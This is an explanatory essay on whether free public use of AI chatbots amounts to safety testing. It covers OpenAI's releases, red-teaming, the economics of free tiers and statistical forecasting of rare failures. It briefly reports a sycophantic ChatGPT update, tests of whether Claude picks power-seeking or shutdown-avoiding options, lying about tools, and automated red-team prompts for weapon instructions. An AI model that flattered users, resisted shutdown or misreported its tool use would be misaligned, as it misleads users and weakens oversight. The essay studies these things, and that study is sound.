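# Free public access to AI models as a form of safety testing

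## What does it mean to say that free users test an AI system?

Several companies that build AI chatbots offer a *free tier*, a version that anyone may use without paying, usually with limits on use. Some free tiers give access to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers check their models before release, but they also learn about many failures afterwards from how people use them. A *failure* here is an output or action of a model that its developer did not intend and that harms or could harm someone. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term *iterative deployment* for releasing successive models to the public and using what it learns to improve the next one. Some critics call the same practice an experiment on the public.

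Free users test an AI system by using it for their own purposes, such as getting help with a cover letter or a rash. Unlike professional testers, they are not assigned to look for faults and write them up, so the developer learns of failures in other ways. A user may press a thumbs-down button or fill in a form, or the company's monitoring may detect misuse. The conversation itself may also become training material. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that ChatGPT improves through further training on the conversations people have with it. Paying customers supply the same kinds of evidence, so free access adds to the pool of informal testers but is not its only source.

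### How developers train, check and release a chat model

Language models are first trained to predict text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the language model GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives, so it does not reliably answer questions and has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous ones.

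A further round of training turns such a model into an assistant. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative responses to the same message by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. The chat model then generated responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

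A *reward signal* is a score used to train a model. By 2025 OpenAI was combining many of them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what OpenAI's signals are meant to measure, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and validate users against the facts or their own interest.

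Developers therefore usually correct a failure by changing the examples or reward signals and retraining the model, or by putting a filter around it, rather than by fixing a faulty line of code. Either remedy can miss cases or create new faults. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it noted that training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

*Pre-release testing* covers all the checks a developer runs before the public can use a model. In its 2025 account OpenAI described several layers:

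- Automated evaluations put fixed sets of problems to the model, in mathematics, coding and general conversation.
- Experienced staff talk with it at length, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. At that time they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Models that may be at the frontier undergo extra tests for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

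Frontier models also go through *red-teaming*, in which people or programs are assigned to try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults they find. Red-teamers may work for the developer or come from outside.

The *A/B test* comes last. The developer gives some users the new version and others the old one, often without telling them, and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use. These users are members of the public, so the line between testing and releasing a model is less sharp than the term "pre-release" suggests.

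### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In its first widely noticed decision about release, OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It said people might use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a much smaller version and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

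MIT Technology Review pointed out that the plan for a *staged release* came only in May. The term now usually means opening a model to successively larger groups, with a review between stages, but GPT-2's stages were successively larger models, each open to anyone. A medium-sized version came out in May and a larger one, with 774 million parameters, in August. The full model followed on 5 November, and The Next Web reported the news under the mocking headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

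Most of what OpenAI reported learning between those stages came from invited researchers. In August it named four research partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, and gave some of them questions to study that a public download could not settle. The Cornell group surveyed readers, who gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI treated the small gap as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury group showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist or ideological positions. OpenAI also watched what the public did with the smaller versions and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

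OpenAI changed the form of access with GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the model on its own computers and letting outside programmers send text to it and receive text back through an API. This let the company cut off anyone who misused the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded a copy (OpenAI, 2020). Only approved customers could take part, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it went live. VentureBeat reported that access was free for the first two months. OpenAI said it restricted access because "we can't anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology".

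Two years of GPT-3 use produced the first substantial evidence that developers learn things they had missed by seeing how people use their models. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam that promoted dubious medical products and people who used the model to play out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study then showed that the caps hardly affected the rate of policy violations. The company also found that existing academic test sets often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice.

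OpenAI made these statements about its own product and gave no counts for each kind of misuse, but they are specific enough to be informative. The users were developers whom OpenAI had admitted in limited numbers, at first by approval and later from a waiting list. VentureBeat reported that "tens of thousands" of them were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps. OpenAI therefore discovered unexpected misuse without offering a chatbot to everyone.

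On 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It published a list of known faults, including plausible but wrong answers and occasional compliance with harmful instructions, and asked users to report problematic outputs through the interface. It was particularly interested in harm that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", which red-teaming covers poorly because red-teamers are trying to break the model.

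OpenAI also offered a small reward for feedback. Under the rules of its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*, up to twenty people could each win $500 in API credits, for a maximum total of $10,000. Entries closed on 31 December. Three employees judged them, giving equal weight to what an entry revealed about harm in ordinary use, its novelty, and its ideas for gathering feedback from a wider set of people. Entrants had to be adults and waived any claim against OpenAI arising from the contest, including claims for injury or death. Some ChatGPT users therefore did knowingly act as testers on stated terms, but because they had chosen to enter a competition, we can infer little from their position about that of other users.

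OpenAI had not planned its trial for the number of people who joined. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to the same account.

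OpenAI's reasoning had also reversed since 2020. It had limited access to GPT-3 partly because it was uncertain about the consequences, but it opened ChatGPT to the public partly in the hope of hearing about "issues that we are not already aware of". OpenAI would answer that the earlier releases had taught it enough to widen access, since it credited lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its model for writing code, with reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. That is a reasonable argument for wider access, though it does not by itself show that OpenAI had to open ChatGPT to everyone at once.

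### OpenAI's reasons, in 2023 and now

On 5 April 2023 OpenAI gave three general reasons for learning from real use. The first was that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The second was that nobody can fully predict how people will abuse the technology, but a company that runs the service can watch for actual abuse and respond to it. The third was that society needs time to adjust to increasingly capable AI, which people understand better once they have used it.

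Only the points about the laboratory and about abuse concern testing. The argument about adjustment depends on what the public learns, so it would hold even if OpenAI learned nothing from its users or the model had no faults.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI presented real use as an addition to pre-release testing. It wrote that it tests every new system rigorously and consults outside experts, and that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. It described opening new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". At that point, only paying subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, so they, rather than free users, were the first members of the public to try OpenAI's best model there. Free users can still get a new generation of models later. OpenAI announced a global rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT in October 2026, promising it "for everyone" in the heading.

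OpenAI still makes this argument. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, describes AI progress as a continuous series of steps, so that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends largely on whether lessons from one model apply to the next. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that the method works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and doubts that OpenAI's systems will always differ so little. OpenAI itself acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

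The same page started a dispute about the release of GPT-2. OpenAI described its handling of the model as the disproportionate caution of people who expected AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, replied that it was fully consistent with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. The documents from 2019 mostly support him. From May onwards, OpenAI released the model in steps and published findings as it went, although the February announcement contained no such schedule. Nolan reported that Brundage was more worried that, if past caution looks foolish, a company may keep releasing models until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, has since called the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative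 deployment. He reaffirmed that strategy and added that it was not the company's only one.

OpenAI's statements from the autumn of 2026 put more weight on what happens before release. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and that OpenAI will slow or stop deployment when it cannot make the risk acceptable. He also described an evaluation that OpenAI's Astra model had to pass before it could be used more widely, even inside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. The 2023 argument therefore remains, but public release now follows a longer official list of checks.

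### Three claims in one accusation

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Others put it more mildly and say that AI companies have shifted testing onto their users. Either way, the accusation bundles together three claims:

- Users find failures.
- The developer relies on users in place of tests it could have run.
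- Users, and not the developer, bear the cost of the failures.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose a developer ran every known test, released its model, and compensated everyone the model harmed. Its users would almost certainly still find failures, because they would bring situations that no tester had thought of. The developer would have shifted only the discovery of those failures onto its users.

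The claim that users find failures is the easiest to support. It needs only examples of faults discovered through use, and OpenAI's account of GPT-3 already includes some. Showing how many such failures there are, and whether free users in particular find them, takes more evidence.

To show that a developer relies on users in place of tests, a critic has to establish what the developer could have done instead. A failure that appeared after release may have been beyond any test available at the time, or a week of laboratory work might have exposed it. The best evidence is about whether particular tests existed, what they would have required, and whether the developer skipped them. For example, OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it had no specific deployment evaluation for sycophancy when it released that April's update, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It then began adding one.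 Outside scrutiny that a company arranges at its own expense or inconvenience would be evidence against the accusation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such work weakens the accusation to the extent that it takes place before a release and can delay it.

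The claim about cost depends instead on who was harmed, how badly, and who paid for it afterwards. The evidence for this comes from terms of service, court judgments and insurance, and hardly at all from test results. How carefully a developer tests does not determine how much of an injured user's loss it pays for. People who never used the chatbot may also be harmed. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2022, giving the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit the person who publishes the text while degrading the information that everyone else relies on. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it.

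## Why do AI companies give their models away?

Most free software costs its maker almost nothing for each extra user, but every chatbot reply takes computing time that the provider has to pay for. A company that offers a chatbot free to hundreds of millions of people therefore needs a way to recover that money. It may hope to get people into the habit of using the product, sell subscriptions or advertising, collect data that improves the product, or keep users away from its rivals. Most AI companies pursue several of these aims at once.

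### How a free user can pay off

People tend to stay with the assistant they already know, and some of them later ask their employer to buy it. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations is harder to leave, since a rival would know nothing about the user. Companies therefore compete hard to win users early. Meta released Muse, a personal *agent* (an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions), on 8 September 2026. *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Muse reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. OpenAI announced a competing agent, Dots, later that month.

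Free plans also bring in paying subscribers, since the people who most often reach the free version's limits are the most likely to subscribe. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that by December 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, paid. He cautions against comparing that total with the 50 million subscribers OpenAI announced in February, because the older figure left out business plans. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews) reports that in February OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users, and 900 million weekly users in all. With business users included, the paying share rose from about one in fifteen in February to about one in twelve by December.

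Advertising earns money from people who will never subscribe. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, and the ads appeared in February. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence answers or receive users' conversations, and that it would not show ads to users under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By August advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), has since put the figure at $3 billion a year, about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

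Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want free users to spend longer with ChatGPT. It had no such reason when subscriptions were the only way to earn money from them, because extra messages only added to its costs. Free users who send more messages still cost more to serve, but they now also see more advertisements.

Some companies also offer their paid plans free for a limited time. From November 2025, OpenAI gave a year of ChatGPT Go to people in India who signed up during a promotional period. Google had already offered Indian students a free year of its AI Pro plan, and made similar offers to students in the United States and several other countries. It also arranged eighteen free months for customers of Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile network. Students and first-time users are still forming habits, and many would not pay full price yet. Once they settle on one company's product,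 they are also harder for its rivals to win over.

These offers do have value as tests. India has many languages, and people there ask questions that testers in California might never think of. But a company could learn from those questions on the ordinary free plan. Companies commonly sell subscriptions by giving away a paid plan for a fixed period, after which the user must pay or lose it.

### What the accounts show

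OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second quarter and nearly three times the figure of a year earlier, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure omits $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from 金融界, a Chinese financial site. Including that pay, the operating loss was $13.5 billion.

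OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% less than it had hoped for. This figure is a projection that combines what OpenAI earns from current subscriptions with an estimate of a year's usage based on recent data. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year.

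More than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Free users of ChatGPT contribute to that only indirectly, by making the product familiar to the people who choose software at work. The rest comes from subscriptions and advertising, so the free plan matters to OpenAI's income even though most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

Its main rivals finance free access differently. Google can pay for its Gemini assistant with profits from search advertising, and it has a defensive reason to do so, since people who ask ChatGPT their questions may stop using Google's search engine. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its assistant in most countries to choose the advertisements they see on those services. A free assistant can therefore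 be worthwhile for Meta even if the assistant carries no advertisements.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relies mostly on selling to businesses. It said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertisements, and it mocked OpenAI's advertisements in a series of Super Bowl commercials. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million. Dina points out that the comparison with OpenAI makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Even so, Anthropic shows that a company can build a very large AI business without having the largest free audience. For Anthropic, free access works more like a marketing expense that business customers cover.

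### When user data gives a lasting advantage

Collecting data is the motive closest to testing, because the same conversations can show a company both what customers like and where its model fails. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), works out when such data should help a firm keep its lead. They describe a cycle they call *data-enabled learning*, in which a firm learns from how customers use its product and improves it, which brings in more customers to learn from.

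In their basic model an established firm and a newcomer compete for the same customers in period after period. A firm's product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer. Here *s* is its worth without any customer data, *N* is the amount of past custom, and *f*(*N*) is the value added by learning from that custom, which rises until there is nothing more to learn. Each firm discounts the future, so that a dollar in the next period counts as only *δ* dollars now, where *δ* lies between 0 and 1. The newcomer wins if its advantage in *s* is at least

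Δ = (1 − *δ*) × the sum, over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …, of *δ*^*j* × [*f* of the established firm at *N* + *j*, minus *f* of the newcomer at *N* + *j*],

where each firm starts from its own *N*. In words, Δ is the difference between the average values of the two firms' learning over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

As an invented example, suppose the established firm has learned all it can, and its learning is worth 10 in every period. The newcomer starts at 0 and gains 4 each period until it reaches 12, and the two products are otherwise equal. If *δ* is 0.8, the newcomer's learning is worth 7.8 on average, and the established firm keeps its customers. If *δ* is 0.95, the average is 10.8, and the newcomer wins by selling at a loss while its product is still worse. Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* that a firm with less data but more left to learn can afford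 larger subsidies, and can offer even a good product "even for free".

A company might also want to deny users to its rivals. In the model, a firm that wins customers today improves its own product and stops the other firm from improving, and both effects raise the amount it will spend to win them. Subsidies therefore depend on competition, and the losing firm's subsidy shrinks as the winner pulls ahead. The theory suggests that free plans would become less generous if one AI company secured a long lead. This is a possible tendency rather than a forecast, because the model has two firms with perfect information and the chatbot market is very different.

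Data gives a company a lasting advantage only if it adds a lot of value relative to the product's other strengths, keeps adding value as it accumulates, and doesn't go out of date quickly. Competitors must also be unable to buy a substitute or copy the resulting improvements by looking at the product. Hagiu and Wright contrast the smart thermostat, which soon learns a household's preferences and has many competitors, with TikTok's recommendations, which depend on a record of tastes that no one else has.

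It also matters who benefits from the learning. In *across-user learning*, data from one customer improves the product for others, which helps the firm attract new customers. In *within-user learning*, the data improves the product only for the customer who supplied it, which gives that customer a reason to stay. Firms are best protected from competitors when they have both. A chatbot can have both, since its maker can train the next model on many people's conversations and let the current one remember each person's conversations.

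Chatbots meet the other conditions only in part. Much of a model's ability comes from general training data, computing power and research, and companies can pay people to write and rate conversations. Ratings of one model's answers may also lose some of their value when a successor makes different mistakes. Landymore attributes OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, although the company had the record number of users. If that many users gave decisive protection, one weak release should have mattered less.

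Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland disagree, arguing in the Network Law Review that more users lead to better training and a better model, which attracts more users and helps pay for further training. That is plausible for companies near the frontier, where small differences in quality may decide who gains customers. But in a Harvard Business Review article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, Hagiu and Wright call the belief that customer data gives an unbeatable edge "usually wrong". They add in *Data-enabled learning: policy implications* that such data usually ties users to a product less tightly than ordinary network effects, such as the need to use the same messaging service as one's friends.

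Rare situations are an important exception. Hagiu and Wright call them *edge cases*, and give the example of a self-driving car in a dust storm. A firm may need only moderate use to make a product 90% accurate and far more to reach 99.99%, but where lives are at stake, most of the economic value may come from that last improvement. Many dangerous chatbot failures are also rare, so a company has both a commercial reason and a safety reason to collect the data that would reveal them.

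### The free plan compared with a red team

If companies offered free access mainly to test their models, one would expect its cost to be comparable to that of other ways of testing. A rough calculation can check this, though every figure in it except the number of users is an assumption.

OpenAI has 1.1 billion free weekly users, after subtracting paying subscribers from its total. If each sends 20 messages a week, or about three a day, together they send 1.14 trillion a year. At half a cent of computing per message, serving them would cost about $5.7 billion a year, or $5.20 per person.

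For comparison, a full-time red team of 1,000 people would cost $300 million a year, assuming $250,000 per person, including overheads, and another $50 million for computing and management. The table uses several values for the cost per message because it is the least certain figure.

| Assumed cost per message | Yearly cost of free users | Multiple of the red team's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cent | $1.1 billion | 4 |
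| 0.5 cent | $5.7 billion | 19 |
| 1 cent | $11.4 billion | 38 |

The two costs would be equal only if a message cost less than 0.03 cents. Under the middle assumption, one year of spending on free users would fund the red team for nineteen years.

Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year would cover about half of the middle cost estimate, although some of that money comes from Go subscribers. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is as much as it costs to serve 46 free users, and ChatGPT has only about eleven free users for each paying one. Plus subscribers also cost money to serve, and they use more computing than free users. Still, a company could reasonably expect the free plan to pay for itself without any benefit from testing. The free plan would also account for only about an eighth of OpenAI's adjusted losses at the third-quarter rate, so it is not the main reason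 the company loses money.

A defender of testing through use could object that a red team and the public do different work. If each of the 1,000 testers held 40 conversations a day for 230 days a year, they would produce about 9 million conversations a year, at about $33 each. Free users hold far more conversations, at a few cents each, and they bring real problems, so the public provides much more variety of use for the money.

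That objection explains why a company would want some free users, but not why it would want a billion. Serving 1% of them would cost $57 million a year on the same assumptions and yield 220 million messages a week. A failure that occurs once in a million messages would still turn up about 220 times a week. One that occurs once in a billion would turn up about once a month, compared with 22 times a week among all free users. The full audience therefore helps with the rarest failures, but only if someone notices them. Past a certain point, a company would probably learn more by paying people to examine the conversations it already has.

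Testing is therefore better described as a by-product of free access than as its purpose, at least now. The original ChatGPT is a partial exception, since OpenAI released it partly to gather feedback. Evidence from free users is just as useful when testing is a by-product, but commercial considerations then largely determine how many people take part, who they are and which model they use.

### Whose data companies use, and who gets new models first

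How companies treat business customers supports this reading. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally do not train on business customers' data by default, whereas they may train on individuals' chats unless the user opts out. Businesses use AI for demanding work, such as writing software and handling contracts, where failures could be costly and instructive. Developers would be reluctant to give up so much of this data if they believed they could make models safe only by training on as much real use as possible. They give it up because businesses insist on confidentiality and will otherwise buy from another company.

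Under its 2025 price list for programmers who use Gemini, Google would use data from the free version to improve its products, but not data from the paid version. Data was therefore part of what Google received in return for free access. With ChatGPT, individuals on the Plus plan pay $20 a month, and OpenAI may still use their chats for training by default. Whether ChatGPT users are exempt from this default depends mainly on their bargaining power, and only partly on whether they pay.

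The exemption shows that developers will negotiate over training data, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to failures in workplace use. A company can learn about failures without training on the conversations in which they occur, and its business customers may run their own tests and report the results.

The order in which people get new products fits less well with the idea that free users are the testers. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to its $100-a-month Pro plan and extended the agent to the Plus plan in December, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, so its mistakes can do more immediate damage than a wrong answer in a chat. OpenAI said it had worked with Pro users, its "really eager early adopters", to make Dots more reliable before offering it more widely. Forlini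 also says that OpenAI often starts with its more expensive plans, as it did in May 2025 with Codex, its tool for writing software.

Cost was part of the reason free users were left out of the early trial, and it excluded them as effectively as a deliberate safety policy would have. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had called the agent's abilities "compute-heavy" and said that offering it to the public would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI now says it has made one. By the company's own measure, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks.

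A company that relies on subscriptions has a reason to reserve its newest product for subscribers. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, but in August 2025 it began giving GPT-5 to free and paying users together, with higher limits for those who paid. Companies that rely on advertising, such as Meta, gain more from reaching everyone quickly, and Meta made Muse free to download from the start.

The first members of the public to encounter faults in expensive new products such as Dots have therefore been people who paid for early access, rather than free users. These customers are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI described its Pro users as "the power user audience", and such people may well notice an agent's mistake and know how to undo it. A trial among them can show that a product works for experts but reveal little about how it affects a confused beginner or a lonely teenager. Those users arrive in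 large numbers only when the product becomes cheap or free, and the faults that affect them most may not appear until then.

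## What can millions of users find that a testing team cannot?

Testers can miss a failure because it is too rare to show up in their tests, or because it arises only in circumstances they never create. The public has far more conversations with a model than any testing team, and brings purposes, languages and habits that the team lacks. How much public use adds depends on what a good team could find on its own, and on whether anyone recognises the failures users run into.

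### How rare failures escape a test

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and its developer examines *n* conversations that are representative of public use. The chance that none of them shows the failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the developer sees no failure, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

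100,000 test conversations without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. A very large chatbot might handle about a billion conversations a day, so that could still mean almost 30,000 failures daily. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in the test, but users would encounter it about 1,000 times a day.

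| Representative test conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate if all are clean | Failures a day that the bound allows | Chance that the test reveals a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 95% |
| 9 million | 1 in 3 million | 333 | 99.99% |

The imaginary red team of 1,000 people from the previous section would hold nine million conversations in a year. It would reach 3 million in four months, at a cost of about $100 million. A rich company could therefore find one-in-a-million failures by sheer numbers if its testers behaved like the public. But if a failure occurs once in a billion conversations, the team would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it in a year, while the public would encounter it about once a day.

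Red-teamers can beat these odds because they do not sample at random. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure happens only when someone asks about combining two particular medicines, and one conversation in 10,000 is about that. The model then fails in one of every 100 such conversations, so 300 of them give a 95% chance of finding the failure. One tester holding 40 conversations a day could finish in eight days.

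The tester has to suspect those two medicines, though, because no amount of testing on other subjects will find the fault. A clean result from targeted testing also gives no upper bound on how often the public will see a failure, because the rule of three applies only to representative conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that programs which adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place, and can turn up others too rare to matter in practice.

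### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and his co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to learn more from a small test. An ordinary test records only whether each reply was acceptable. But a language model's replies are partly random, so a question that gets a refusal 99 times may get a dangerous answer the next time. The researchers therefore estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This shows how risky each question is, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

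Most of the risk usually comes from a few questions with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches, which is a rough guide to the worst of *n* questions. To predict how *Q*(*n*) grows, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line as log *n* increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

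Suppose that in a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, *Q*(100) is one in a million, or 10^−6, and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000, or 10^−4. The tenfold increase in *n* has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, to −2.67 at 10,000 questions and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no question in the test produced it more often than about once in 10,000.

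In their main experiment, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

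Some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure describes the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But these errors mostly concerned tiny probabilities, and the predicted and true probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether Claude, given different instructions about its job, would choose options that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. In these multiple-choice tests, the forecasts' average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Another experiment used forecasts to decide which of two models should write questions for an automated red team. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two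 models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

A bad answer can become likely across many questions even if no single question is especially risky. If 100,000 questions each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A small trial might therefore look safe because it included few questions, even if its users resembled everyone who came later.

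The experiments predicted results for at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test contained, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would have cost too much. They also assumed that questions after release would be of the same kinds as those in the test, but people find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to its defences. The method can forecast rare failures, but not failures in situations that the test questions do not cover.

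OpenAI has since tried to make test questions more realistic by taking them from actual use. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model. The new model writes its own replies, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, after removing details that identified users, and looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see data from its real use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

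The study focused on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the replay gave a better estimate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It also did better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all four comparisons. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and 11 coin tosses would give at least eight heads about 11% of the time.

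Replaying conversations cannot reliably reveal the rarest failures. The Decoder reports that the 1.3 million conversations covered four models. If OpenAI had divided them equally, each model's share would have had a 28% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. The method also needs people's recent conversations with the previous model to test the next one, so it reduces the need to try each new model on the public but still depends on users.

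### What testers do not think to try

OpenAI began studying malicious uses of AI in 2018, two years before it opened GPT-3 to outside developers, but it said it still failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and underestimated how common others would be. The medical spam and racist role-play mentioned earlier were among these surprises. A red team can show that a kind of misuse is possible, but a developer needs data from actual use, or a good forecast, to know how common it will be.

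Real use also changed OpenAI's view of propaganda, the danger it had studied most. After the trial in which limits on length did little to prevent violations, it concluded that short posts might be a greater risk than the long articles it had feared, because short posts can amplify misleading content or draw attention to it.

The same experience showed why existing test sets had been a poor guide. Some covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many different problems together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, or prompts in a style real users rarely used. Others left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. Developers could correct all of these faults in a laboratory, but OpenAI recognised them by comparing the tests with what its customers were doing. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal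 with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

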